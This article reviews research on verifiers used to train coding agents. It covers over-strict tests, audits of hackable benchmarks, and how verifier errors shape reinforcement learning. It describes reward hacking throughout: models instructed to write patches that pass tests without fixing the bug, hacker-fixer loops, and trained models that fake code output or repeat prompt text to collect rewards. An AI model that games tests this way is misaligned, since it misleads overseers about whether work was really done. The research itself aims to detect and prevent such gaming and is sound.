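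Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict requirements in the flagged Verified tasks, and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix. With the looser tests, 61% of them passed. Weakening any test lets more patches pass, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of 417 patches that had failed those tests, 29% then passed, most of them on five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way, so that figure is an upper limit on the share of patches wrongly rejected.

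None of these human-built tests rejects every solution, because the benchmark's builders had already confirmed that the developers' own fix passes. The remaining problem is overly strict tests.

VerifierBench may understate how many agent-written verifiers accept some correct solutions and reject others. Only 16 to 23 verifiers per batch did this, but most of the valid variants differ from the reference solution only in presentation. For example, the four correct patches for the Django task all make the same repair, so a verifier that accepted only that repair would appear to make no errors.

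### What the two kinds of rejection mean for training

Yin and colleagues didn't train any models with their verifiers, so what follows is an inference from how reinforcement learning uses rewards.

A verifier that rejects every attempt gives every rollout the same reward, so under GRPO it wastes the task and the compute spent on it but doesn't teach the model anything wrong. Builders who try each task before training and drop those that no attempt solves would still lose the task but waste little compute on it.

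The waste can still be considerable. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-generated web environments could be completed, and that training on them worked poorly because so many failures were unrelated to the model's behaviour. Those failures came from broken websites rather than bad verifiers, and the training used a different algorithm, but a verifier that rejects every solution to a possible task gives the model just as little useful feedback.

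The tasks that remain would also be a skewed sample. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers passed 92.8% of correct solutions for function-call tasks but only 31.0% for state tasks. If most of the difference comes from all-reject verifiers, discarding them would remove far more state tasks than function-call tasks, and the model would get less practice at the work that is hardest to verify.

Running a verifier on one known correct solution exposes any verifier that rejects everything. In the main results, GPT-6 Astra's verifiers rejected the reference solution on 67 of the 222 tasks, and one run per task would have found them all. CUA-Gym includes this check by requiring a full score for the finished state. The check requires a solution that someone has reason to trust, which the agents in VerifierBench did not have.

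A verifier that rejects only some valid approaches is more harmful than one that rejects them all, because it gives correct rollouts different rewards. Suppose all 16 rollouts solve a task, but four use an approach that the verifier rejects. Those four get an advantage of about −1.7 and the others about +0.6, so training pushes the model away from a method that works. The bank verifier could have this effect in training, even though it rejects all nine hidden solutions in the benchmark. Those solutions all look up the customer's disputes, but some training rollouts might not. If the rest of the verifier works, those rollouts would pass, and the model would learn to avoid a harmless lookup.

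One known solution often won't reveal this kind of fault. If a share q of correct solutions use the rejected approach, the chance that at least one of k independent correct solutions does is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 20%, one solution exposes the fault 20% of the time, and a set of five exposes it 67% of the time. If q is 5%, a set of five exposes it only 23% of the time. Solutions from the same model tend to use the same approach, which lowers the chances for a set of five. When a solution fails, someone still has to decide whether the solution or the verifier is at fault.

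A builder can also create the variation deliberately. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, altered a correct sequence of actions in ways known either to keep it valid or to break it, then checked whether its verifier could tell the difference. Because the developers already know which variants are valid, they know the verifier is wrong when it rejects one of those, but the method covers only the variations they think of.

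Alternatively, a language model can make the final decision. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that checks written purely as code could reject successful work when the synthetic environment had small faults. When a language model judged the result with the help of those checks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the verdicts scored 65.9% instead of 60.0% on a function-calling benchmark.

Giving the agent a reference solution prevents it from writing verifiers that reject every solution, but can make it more likely to write ones that reject some correct solutions. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), language models that could see the developers' fixes wrote additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. One task is to fix a crash that occurs when a testing tool displays certain data. The developers' fix also shortens the displayed text to 42 characters, which the bug report doesn't require, and the new tests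 rejected correct fixes that left the text longer. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests that depended on such details of the developers' fix.

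## How often tests accept wrong work, and whether agents can repair them

Running one correct solution is enough to reveal a verifier that rejects everything, but a verifier that accepts wrong solutions is harder to detect because a wrong solution that passes looks like a success. Builders of software tasks usually confirm that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the gold patch, the reference solution, which in most cases is the developers' own fix. Tests can meet both conditions and still accept a patch that fixes only the example in the test. To discover this, a builder needs a wrong patch that passes and a way to know that it is wrong.

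*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) searched for such patches in benchmarks and in data already used to train a model. The first version, from June 2026, reported that 28.6% of the tasks were hackable. The November 2026 version lowers this to 22.4% and withdraws most of the repairs the first version counted.

### Comparing a passing patch with the gold patch

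Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 propose up to three patches for each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two Python projects. The patches were meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan gave the model the bug report, the tests that a fix has to pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and told it to submit something different from the gold patch. He ran 127 of the proposed patches, and 25 of them passed, on 14 tasks.

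A program first compares the text of each passing patch with the gold patch, ignoring spaces and comments. If they differ, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a probe, a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Claude also marks which inputs the bug report describes. Rajan runs the probe twice on the gold patch, drops any input whose result changes between the runs, and then runs the remaining inputs on the attacker's patch.

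Suppose a bug report complains that a function prints years before 1000 without their leading zeros, and the tests try only the year 987. An attacker could add the zero for that year alone:

| Input | Does the report describe it? | Gold patch | Attacker's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 987 | Yes | 0987 | 0987 |
| Year 45 | Yes | 0045 | 45 |
| Year 2026 | No | 2026 | 2026 |
| No year | No | error | empty text |

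When the year is 45, the patch doesn't do what the report asks. The two patches also differ when the year is missing, but the report doesn't cover that case. Rajan counts a task as hackable if its tests accept a patch with either kind of difference, and also gives a stricter rate that counts only cases the report describes.

On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was the gold patch with at most trivial changes. That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. Rajan read the 20 remaining patches before running the probes, and reached the same conclusion as the probes about which ones behave like the gold patch. Counting only the patches that looked like deliberate hacks on that reading, 8 tasks (16.3%) were hackable.

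### How the rate depends on the attacker

A newer attacking model hacked far more of the same tasks:

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, mean of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold excerpt, mean of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A hackability rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker. It also depends on the number of attempts. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, but 35 different tasks across all three.

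The last row is closer to training, where a model never sees the gold patch. In that row, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches (31%) matched the gold patch, compared with 6 of 141 when it saw the excerpt. For a small bug, the correct fix is often the shortest way to pass, even for a model told to cheat. The attacker may also have remembered some fixes from its training data. An audit that counted every successful attack as a hack would have wrongly faulted the tests for accepting these correct patches.

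Rajan also checked whether ordinary models pass hackable tasks more often. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 tasks in its first run. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, models passed those tasks 28.6 points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But Sonnet 5.5 had passed only 32 tasks in total, by hacking or otherwise, and flagging all 32 as hackable gives almost the same gap (27.1 points). Most of the gap seems to come from some tasks being easier to pass, so a match between the tasks an audit flags and leaderboard results is only weak evidence that the audit is right.

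### Wrong patches that had already trained a model

Training data shows what models submit when nobody tells them to cheat. SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, released 5,016 attempts used to train an open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan probed one attempt per task in 12 projects, excluding patches whose text matched the gold patch, and got results for 873 attempts.

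| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the gold patch on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Wrong according to at least one of two full model reviews | 92 | 10.5% |
| Wrong according to both reviews | 56 | 6.4% |

The 19.4% is an upper bound on the wrong patches that the probes found, because some of the differences are harmless. The first review judged 91 of the 169 harmless, mostly because they were differences in order, formatting or random numbers. In 15 of those cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did.

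No person labelled any of these cases. Claude models wrote the probes and did all the reviews, including a third review of 40 cases, so the models may share blind spots. Of the patches they judged wrong, some work only for the values in the tests, and others are ordinary incomplete work, such as a patch that loads 400 of 589 components.

The same method gave lower rates on two other training sets. In attempts from R2E-Gym, 16.7% of the probed patches differed on a case in the issue, and 5.4% were wrong according to the first review. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the models judged 2.3% of 384 rewarded attempts wrong.

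In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in SWE-Gym, another training set. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if models from two companies judged it wrong and a script showed that it changed behavior shared by the original code and the gold patch. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches from a small Qwen model, 26.1% were wrong by this rule. Two of the authors read 15 of the patches counted as wrong without seeing the verdicts; one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12. If that sample is typical, the true share of patches with such errors is closer to 17–21%, though the rule also misses patches whose only fault is being incomplete.

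### Repair tests that fail on the gold patch

The obvious remedy is to have an agent write a test that rejects the wrong patch. In Rajan's loop, a language model writes a test meant to block a particular exploit, a patch that passes the existing tests but behaves differently from the gold patch. A gate runs the new test on the gold patch and discards the test if the gold patch fails it. A second model, the judge, then decides whether the test would block the exploit.

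Of the 105 new tests for which the gate got a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. In six failures examined from an earlier run without the gate, the errors included a wrong import, an argument passed twice and an expected result that contradicted the documentation.

To check the judge, Rajan ran the tests on the exploits too. Across four versions of the loop, the judge said 92 times that a test would block its exploit, and execution could decide 61 of these verdicts:

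| What happened when the test ran | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the gold patch and failed the exploit (judge right) | 5 | 26 |
| Failed the gold patch (judge wrong) | 14 | 0 |
| Passed both (judge wrong) | 0 | 16 |

The judge was wrong on 30 of the 61 verdicts, including 16 of the 42 verdicts from versions with the gate. The gate guarantees that a new test accepts the gold patch, but a test that checks nothing also accepts it.

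Errors like these add up, because a task counts as repaired only if the new tests block all of its known exploits. Without the gate, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one. With the gate, execution confirmed at most two.

The gated versions were at a disadvantage, though, because a later run had overwritten the file of exploits and the model wrote tests against the wrong ones. Another script ran the tests even when a patch had not fully applied. Neither fault produced an error message, so a pipeline that relies on execution also has to confirm that it ran the intended code.

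### Running each new test on the wrong patch too

Rajan's later procedure runs each test and accepts it only if the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails, instead of relying on the judge's verdict on whether the test works. A search through the rest of the SWE-smith attempts brought the number of wrong fixes to 324. Of these, 290 (90%) received a test that met this condition, as did all nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces.

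This result isn't directly comparable to the one or two repaired tasks out of eight, because the 290 tests each reject one patch from an ordinary attempt, whereas the repair loop had to block every deliberate exploit of a task. The later result does show that models can write useful repair tests if running them filters out the bad ones.

A verified test shows only that the patch and the gold patch behave differently, which they would also do if the patch were a valid alternative. The judgment that the patch is wrong therefore still depends on the model reviews. The test also provides little evidence about other patches. Rajan wrote tests against 12 wrong patches for eight tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark with tests written from scratch. The new tests also rejected 19 other patches for those tasks that had passed before, and no model or person has reviewed those 19.

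Human repair takes many hours and can also leave tests open to hacking. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then hacked 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version, given two attempts at each, one with the tests hidden and one with them visible. All 23 now have a test that blocks the hack.

### Two audits of DeepSWE

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the task statement instead of the gold patch. They argue that tests based only on the statement may check for wrong results, while tests based only on the gold patch may require details nobody asked for. Their audit agent lists what the statement requires, looks for requirements that a passing attempt may have missed, and writes a test for each. Each test must pass on the gold patch and fail on the attempt. A reviewing agent then decides from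 the statement alone whether the test is fair.

This process refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts by frontier models (34.4%). On SWE-bench Verified it refuted only 7.6%, even though Sonnet 5.5 hacked more than half of Rajan's tasks from that benchmark. Tests that a determined attacker can get past may still be fairly accurate on ordinary attempts, at least until training rewards models for passing them.

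On DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of passing attempts. Rajan probed 1,344 passing patches from the same benchmark and found only 12 wrong (0.9%). The audits used attempts from different models, and Rajan left out tasks that already had a repair, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap.

The two audits may have found similar amounts of different behaviour but counted different shares of it as wrong, which would explain the gap. In Rajan's intermediate figures, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) gave a different answer from the gold patch on a requirement in the instructions, which is close to the share that TestJack refuted. Two models both classified 47 of these as wrong. A stricter review then confirmed 12 of the 47, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. People could settle how much of the different behaviour matters by reading a few hundred of the same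 attempts without knowing either audit's verdict.

A cheaper version of TestJack audits a few attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit refuted, at about 15% of the cost. But the full audit refuted only 49.2% of the attempts that the cheaper version rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task statements. The cheaper version's results are a better guide to how tests would perform in training, where a reward test has to judge every attempt at its task, including ones the test's author never saw.

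SWE-ABS, which bases its tests on the gold patch, rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing submissions to SWE-bench Verified, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. On the newer benchmarks that Yao and colleagues used for this comparison, it found only 9.9% of the attempts that the full audit refuted. SWE-ABS writes its tests before seeing any attempts, so it has to predict their errors.

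### Scoring generated tests on many patches

The repair experiments evaluate each new test on one correct patch and one wrong one. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task across 619 tasks. They had agents write tests from each task's issue and ran the tests on all of that task's patches.

| Model | Tests fail on the bug and pass the gold patch | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
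|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The first column of results corresponds to the usual check on a software task. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests passed that check on 59.3% of tasks but judged every patch correctly, as the last column requires, on only 9.2%. The last column is a severe standard, because a suite that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would judge all 134 patches correctly on only about a quarter of tasks. But the tests are far less accurate than that. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected half of the correct patches, and they would score 39 under VerifierBench's scoring rule, compared with 53 for Claude Opus 5's tests.

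Lu and colleagues also removed tasks that were easy for test writers, so the rates don't apply to software tasks in general. They labelled a patch as correct if it passed the official tests, which can be wrong. In one task, a web server should accept several default addresses. A generated test didn't check their order, while the official tests required a particular one. The generated test also required an error when the setting was empty. The issue specifies neither the order nor the error, so it isn't clear that accepting the "wrong" patch was a mistake.

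*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a simpler failure: a generated test fails on the original code and passes on the gold patch, but it covers only part of the required behaviour, so a wrong patch passes too. Passing a fair test shows only that one case works, although failing it does show that something is wrong.

Scores on many patches can also help choose training data. Lu and colleagues selected examples of test writing either by the gold patch alone or by how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. A model trained on the second set classified every patch correctly on 3.2% of tasks, compared with 2.3% for a model trained on the first set and 1.3% for one trained on neither. It also repaired slightly more bugs, but the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two selection methods was statistically significant.

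### Attacking and repairing in a loop

All of these methods need a gold patch. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) relies more on repeated attacks. The researchers first had three frontier models attack 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the verifiers. A language model judged which passing attempts were hacks and flagged at least one hack on 323 tasks (16%). The researchers checked 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

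They then set three agents to work on each verifier. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier to block the attack, and a solver tries to do the task honestly. The loop keeps the change only if the solver passes. It then starts again with the new verifier, because the hacker often finds another gap once one is closed.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added more safeguards. Its verifier runs on a separate machine that receives only the files it needs. Before accepting a change, the system has a model review it, replays known good solutions and has a solver retry the task without hints. The table shows attacks by models stronger than the ones in the loop.

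| Tasks and attacker | Successful attacks | Successful honest attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 0% | 98% → 0% (98% after a later correction) |
| Zhong and colleagues, Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 | 70% → 12% | 93% → 91% |
| Zeng and colleagues, same tasks, attacker can read the verifier | 99% → 63% | 93% → 91% |

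The KernelBench result shows why the solver matters. KernelBench asks for fast code for graphics processors, and to save money the researchers checked each change with the reference solution instead of a solver. The reference solution doesn't use the standard method that the task instructions recommend, so it kept passing after the fixer blocked that method along with the attacks, even though the final verifier rejected every honest attempt. The checks in VerifierBench had the same weakness, because agents tested their verifiers only on solutions that their mistaken conditions allowed.

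A solver only partly prevents this, since one honest success shows only that at least one valid approach still passes. On Terminal-Bench, the first loop added a check to a task about debugging a statistical model, and the check rejected solvers that had legitimately changed the formula the model minimises. The newer loop harmed honest attempts much less, probably partly because of its replays, although it also used different models and tasks.

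Even after repair, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 63% of attacks when it could read the verifier (last row). Models in training normally can't read it, but the result still matters for training because they get thousands of attempts and a reward for every gap they find.

### Stronger tests as a training reward

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied repair at the scale of a training set, starting with 17,861 tasks whose tests fail on the original code and pass on the gold patch. An agent wrote plausible but wrong patches for each task and ran the tests on them. It classed the tests as too loose on 5,351 tasks (30.0%) and too strict on 3,143 (17.6%). One test for inverting a black-and-white image did not check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

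Of the three source collections, Scale-SWE had tests that were too loose most often (35.5%). A model wrote each of its issues from the tests, which ensures that the issue mentions what the tests check, but the issue can also include requirements that the tests don't check.

To strengthen the tests, an agent produced new suites for 4,909 of the 5,351 loose tasks. It saw the gold patch but had to base every new check on the issue or on the project's established behaviour. The system accepted the new tests if they passed the gold patch and failed on the original code, but the loose tests had already met that condition. Liu and colleagues later added a requirement that the new tests reject a wrong patch that the old ones accept, but they have applied it to only 20 tasks, and only after training. It is therefore unknown how many of the 4,909 new suites reject wrong patches that the old ones accept.

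The training results are better evidence that many of the old tests accept wrong patches. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. The copy trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Yet by step 250, the copy trained with the new tests had mastered only 29.0% of its training tasks, compared with 40.9% for the other. We would expect this pattern if the old tests had been passing wrong patches. But the comparison seems to rest on one run of each kind, and the project's main training run did not use the new tests.

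Zhang and colleagues found no such gain with three runs of each kind. They added 493 tests to 143 of their 512 training tasks, and kept a test only if the gold patch and every patch they had not classed as wrong passed it. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample. Scores fell by 0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and rose by 1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, both well within the variation between runs.

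The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues chose tasks because their tests were loose and strengthened the tests on every one, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed about a quarter of theirs. Both groups also measured progress with benchmarks whose tests accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer wrong patches might not score higher.

### What execution can decide

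Running code can settle any question about what it does, including whether the gold patch passes a new test, whether that test rejects the wrong patch it was written for, and whether a patch applied in full. Rajan's judge was wrong on about half of the verdicts that execution could check, so builders have little reason to ask a model when they can run the code. One run may not be enough, though. *AuraForge* (2026), which examines tests for security fixes, describes tests with time or memory limits that sometimes fail even the original developers' fix.

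Running verifiers can also reveal loose checks without an attacker. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan damaged the reference solution's results in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran the verifiers on them. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong results, and attacks by language models had not exposed any of the five.

Four of the five were easy to fix. The fifth accepted a map in which every value was 1.34 times too large. Some legitimate methods for producing these maps underestimate the values, so somebody who knows the field has to decide how large an error is acceptable. AuraForge raises a similar question about whether a security fix must also cover a related bug that the vulnerability report doesn't mention. Nobody can settle either question by running more code, because the answer depends on what the task is supposed to require.

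A reviewer can't always settle this from the gold patch either. Liu and colleagues' agent judged that 5.2% of the gold patches in their tasks failed to fix the issue or fixed only part of it. Even a good gold patch contains choices that the task leaves open, so the reviewer has to read the task statement and decide which differences matter. If the statement doesn't specify the behaviour, the builder can add the missing requirement, as Liu and colleagues did for 1,233 tasks, or loosen the test to accept both behaviours.

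## What verifier errors do to the trained model

Screening and repair leave some wrong verdicts in any large training set, so developers need to know which ones are worth removing. They can't judge this from error rates alone, because a verifier that gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong can still train a model well, while one that rarely errs at the start can ruin the model. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the most important factor is whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. The original experiments mostly support this, although some of the survey's figures need updating.

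### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a share q of the model's attempts at a task are correct. The verifier passes each correct attempt with probability t and each wrong one with probability f. Its errors are random, which means that it draws them afresh on every attempt, whatever the answer looks like. Since J = t − f, the average reward is

m = qt + (1 − q)f = f + qJ

GRPO compares each reward with the average of its group. In a large group, the expected differences are

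correct attempt: t − m = (1 − q)J

wrong attempt: f − m = −qJ

With a perfect verifier, correct attempts score 1 − q above the average reward and wrong ones score q below it, where q is the share of attempts that are correct. Random verifier errors multiply both expected gaps by J = t − f, where t is the share of correct attempts the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong attempts it accepts. For example, if q is 25%, t is 90% and f is 10%, then J is 0.8 and the average reward is 0.3. Correct attempts then score an expected 0.6 above the average instead of 0.75, and wrong ones score 0.2 below it instead of 0.25.

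GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(m(1 − m)). In the example, verifier errors raise this from 0.433 to 0.458, so the gap between correct and wrong attempts falls to 76% of its original size instead of 80%. The gap shrinks more on hard tasks, where false acceptances weaken the boost that GRPO gives to rare successes. If the model succeeds only 2% of the time, the same verifier leaves 35% of the gap in a very large group and about 61% in a group of 16.

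These are averages, and a mistaken pass in a group of wrong attempts can still push the model the wrong way. But when errors are random, a different wrong attempt passes each time, and the pushes largely cancel over many groups.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this calculation to a theory of the whole training run. If J is positive, the share of wrong attempts falls towards zero. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if J is negative, it gets worse. In this theory, noise that leaves J positive changes only how fast the model learns. At a J of 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point.

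To test the theory, they trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program on the problem's tests, then flipped the pass-or-fail verdicts at chosen rates. They did five training runs of 1,410 steps at each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 held-out problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Held-out problems solved after training |
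|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts, but none of the noisy runs reached 20.8%, so the experiment doesn't show that they would eventually have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction that noisy runs catch up, using two smaller Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Many more attempts per problem did not close the accuracy gap that the injected errors had opened. Even in theory, the final accuracy depends on J if the developer uses the common safeguard of penalising the model for moving away from its starting point.

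The two settings with a J of 0.3 also differ, by 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formulas for late training, but under those formulas the verifier that rejects no correct work should do better, and here it did worse. The standard deviation is a better explanation. That verifier accepts 70% of wrong programs, so when the model rarely succeeds, most attempts still pass and a pass carries little weight. For a task the model solves 12.8% of the time, in groups of eight as in the experiment, the expected gap between correct and wrong attempts is about 25% larger with the strict verifier. Once the model solves the task more than half the time, the gap is larger with the lenient one.

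Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied how verifier errors cluster in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short exercises from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), each with three tests. In one version, they selected each group of attempts with probability p and inverted all its verdicts. Without this noise, the model scored 89.0% on 90 held-out exercises. Its score fell by at most one percentage point for p up to 20%, by about two points at 30%, and substantially at 40%.

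Gupta and Joshi's survey cites this study as evidence that training tolerates up to 15% noise. The revised paper, which reports the figures above, says they do not establish a general threshold. At 20% noise, the confidence interval runs from 2.9 points below the clean result to 1.8 points above it. The survey also cites the study for the advice to favour precision, but the revised paper says its experiments cannot separate the effects of false acceptance and false rejection.

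Inverting every verdict in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the expected signal shrinks to (1 − 2p) times its normal size, and the ranking within each group is either fully right or fully reversed. Flipping verdicts for individual attempts scrambles the ranking. At p = 10%, inverting whole groups lowered the model's best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while flipping individual attempts lowered it to 86.4% and flipping individual test results lowered it to 85.4%. All three kinds of error have the same effect on the average reward of a correct or wrong attempt, so J alone does not predict how much the score will fall. Most of these settings had only one or two runs.

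*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions in mathematics training, according to Gupta and Joshi, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Results from one family of models therefore may not apply to another.

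Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge, a language model that predicts whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 87.1% with a judge of 30 billion parameters. With a judge of 4 billion, its score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's ratings kept rising. This pattern suggests that the model was learning to write programs that the small judge wrongly accepts, though they did only one run with each judge.

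### When the same wrong answer always passes

A test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it again, so the error is persistent. Some persistent errors affect only one task, such as a wrong expected output in a test. Others depend on a feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word, and can affect every task in the training set.

Persistent errors can affect training very differently from random errors that occur at the same rates. In the earlier example, the verifier accepts 10% of wrong attempts and the average reward is 0.3. Suppose the accepted wrong attempts are always the ones that take a certain shortcut. Each of them scores 0.7 above the average reward, while correct attempts average only 0.6 above it. Wrong attempts as a whole still average 0.2 below it, and J is still 0.8, but training now reinforces the shortcut every time the model uses it.

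In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums of long decimal numbers. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers always knew the models' true accuracy. They built specific faults into the verifier and trained two models for 500 steps. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
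|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects every answer in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

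The random errors did limited damage, although rejecting half of the correct answers lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points. The two models avoided the persistent false rejections in the fourth row by changing their format. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by repeating English words, so both still improved, but later. A model can't avoid rejection this way if the verifier rejects every answer to a task.

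With false acceptance, the models learned the shortcut instead. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every attempt passed after about 50 steps, so the groups no longer contained any differences to learn from and accuracy plateaued. Accuracy also plateaued when the verifier rewarded the word "Certainly", because the models added the word and carried on with mostly correct arithmetic. When it rewarded "python", the models instead wrote something that looked like code and made up its output.

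This collapse does not fit the theory for random errors. The "python" verifier never rejects a correct answer, so t is 1, J can't fall below zero at any stage, and the theory predicts learning or, at worst, no change. But the verifier always passes an attempt written in the style of code, while it passes an ordinary calculation only if it is right. Once the code style has spread, the reward no longer favours correct arithmetic.

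### Which shortcuts take hold

To find out why some shortcuts are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase that guaranteed a pass. For each phrase, they measured how often the model used it before this training. They also measured the phrase's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to attempts containing it. A negative value means these attempts are less likely than others to be right.

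| Phrase that guarantees a pass | Share of attempts at the start | Conditional advantage | Correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the model learned to repeat without answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and correct work displaced it before it could spread. Phrases associated with correct work led to plateaus in both cases.

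A model also can't learn a shortcut it never tries. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in training, so the fault did not harm it. Whether a verifier is safe therefore depends partly on what the model it trains tends to write.

A verifier that accepts a narrower range of wrong answers can do more harm to the trained model. The researchers changed the near-miss rule to accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The half range seems to teach the model to aim too high or too low, while the full range rewards guesses on both sides of the right answer.

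A shortcut does much less harm if it sometimes fails. When "python" guaranteed a pass only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the word at all. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, an explanation that isn't in the original paper. The formula suggests a simpler reason, which is that a wrong attempt that passes half the time has a positive expected advantage only while the average reward is below 0.5. As the model gets better at the task, the average rises above 0.5 and training starts to discourage the shortcut. This doesn't happen with a shortcut that always works, because its reward is never below the average.

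### Leaky tests on ordinary programming tasks

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors already present in a widely used test suite, which are more realistic than a verifier that accepts every answer containing "python". Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing the comparison and the margin for a meaningful difference before any results came in.

Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, and repeated this with five random seeds. One copy got its rewards from MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other from the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per task. Zhang also used the extra tests to score both copies on 292 held-out tasks.

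The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on the held-out tasks the copy trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The whole interval was within the preregistered margin of 1.5 points.

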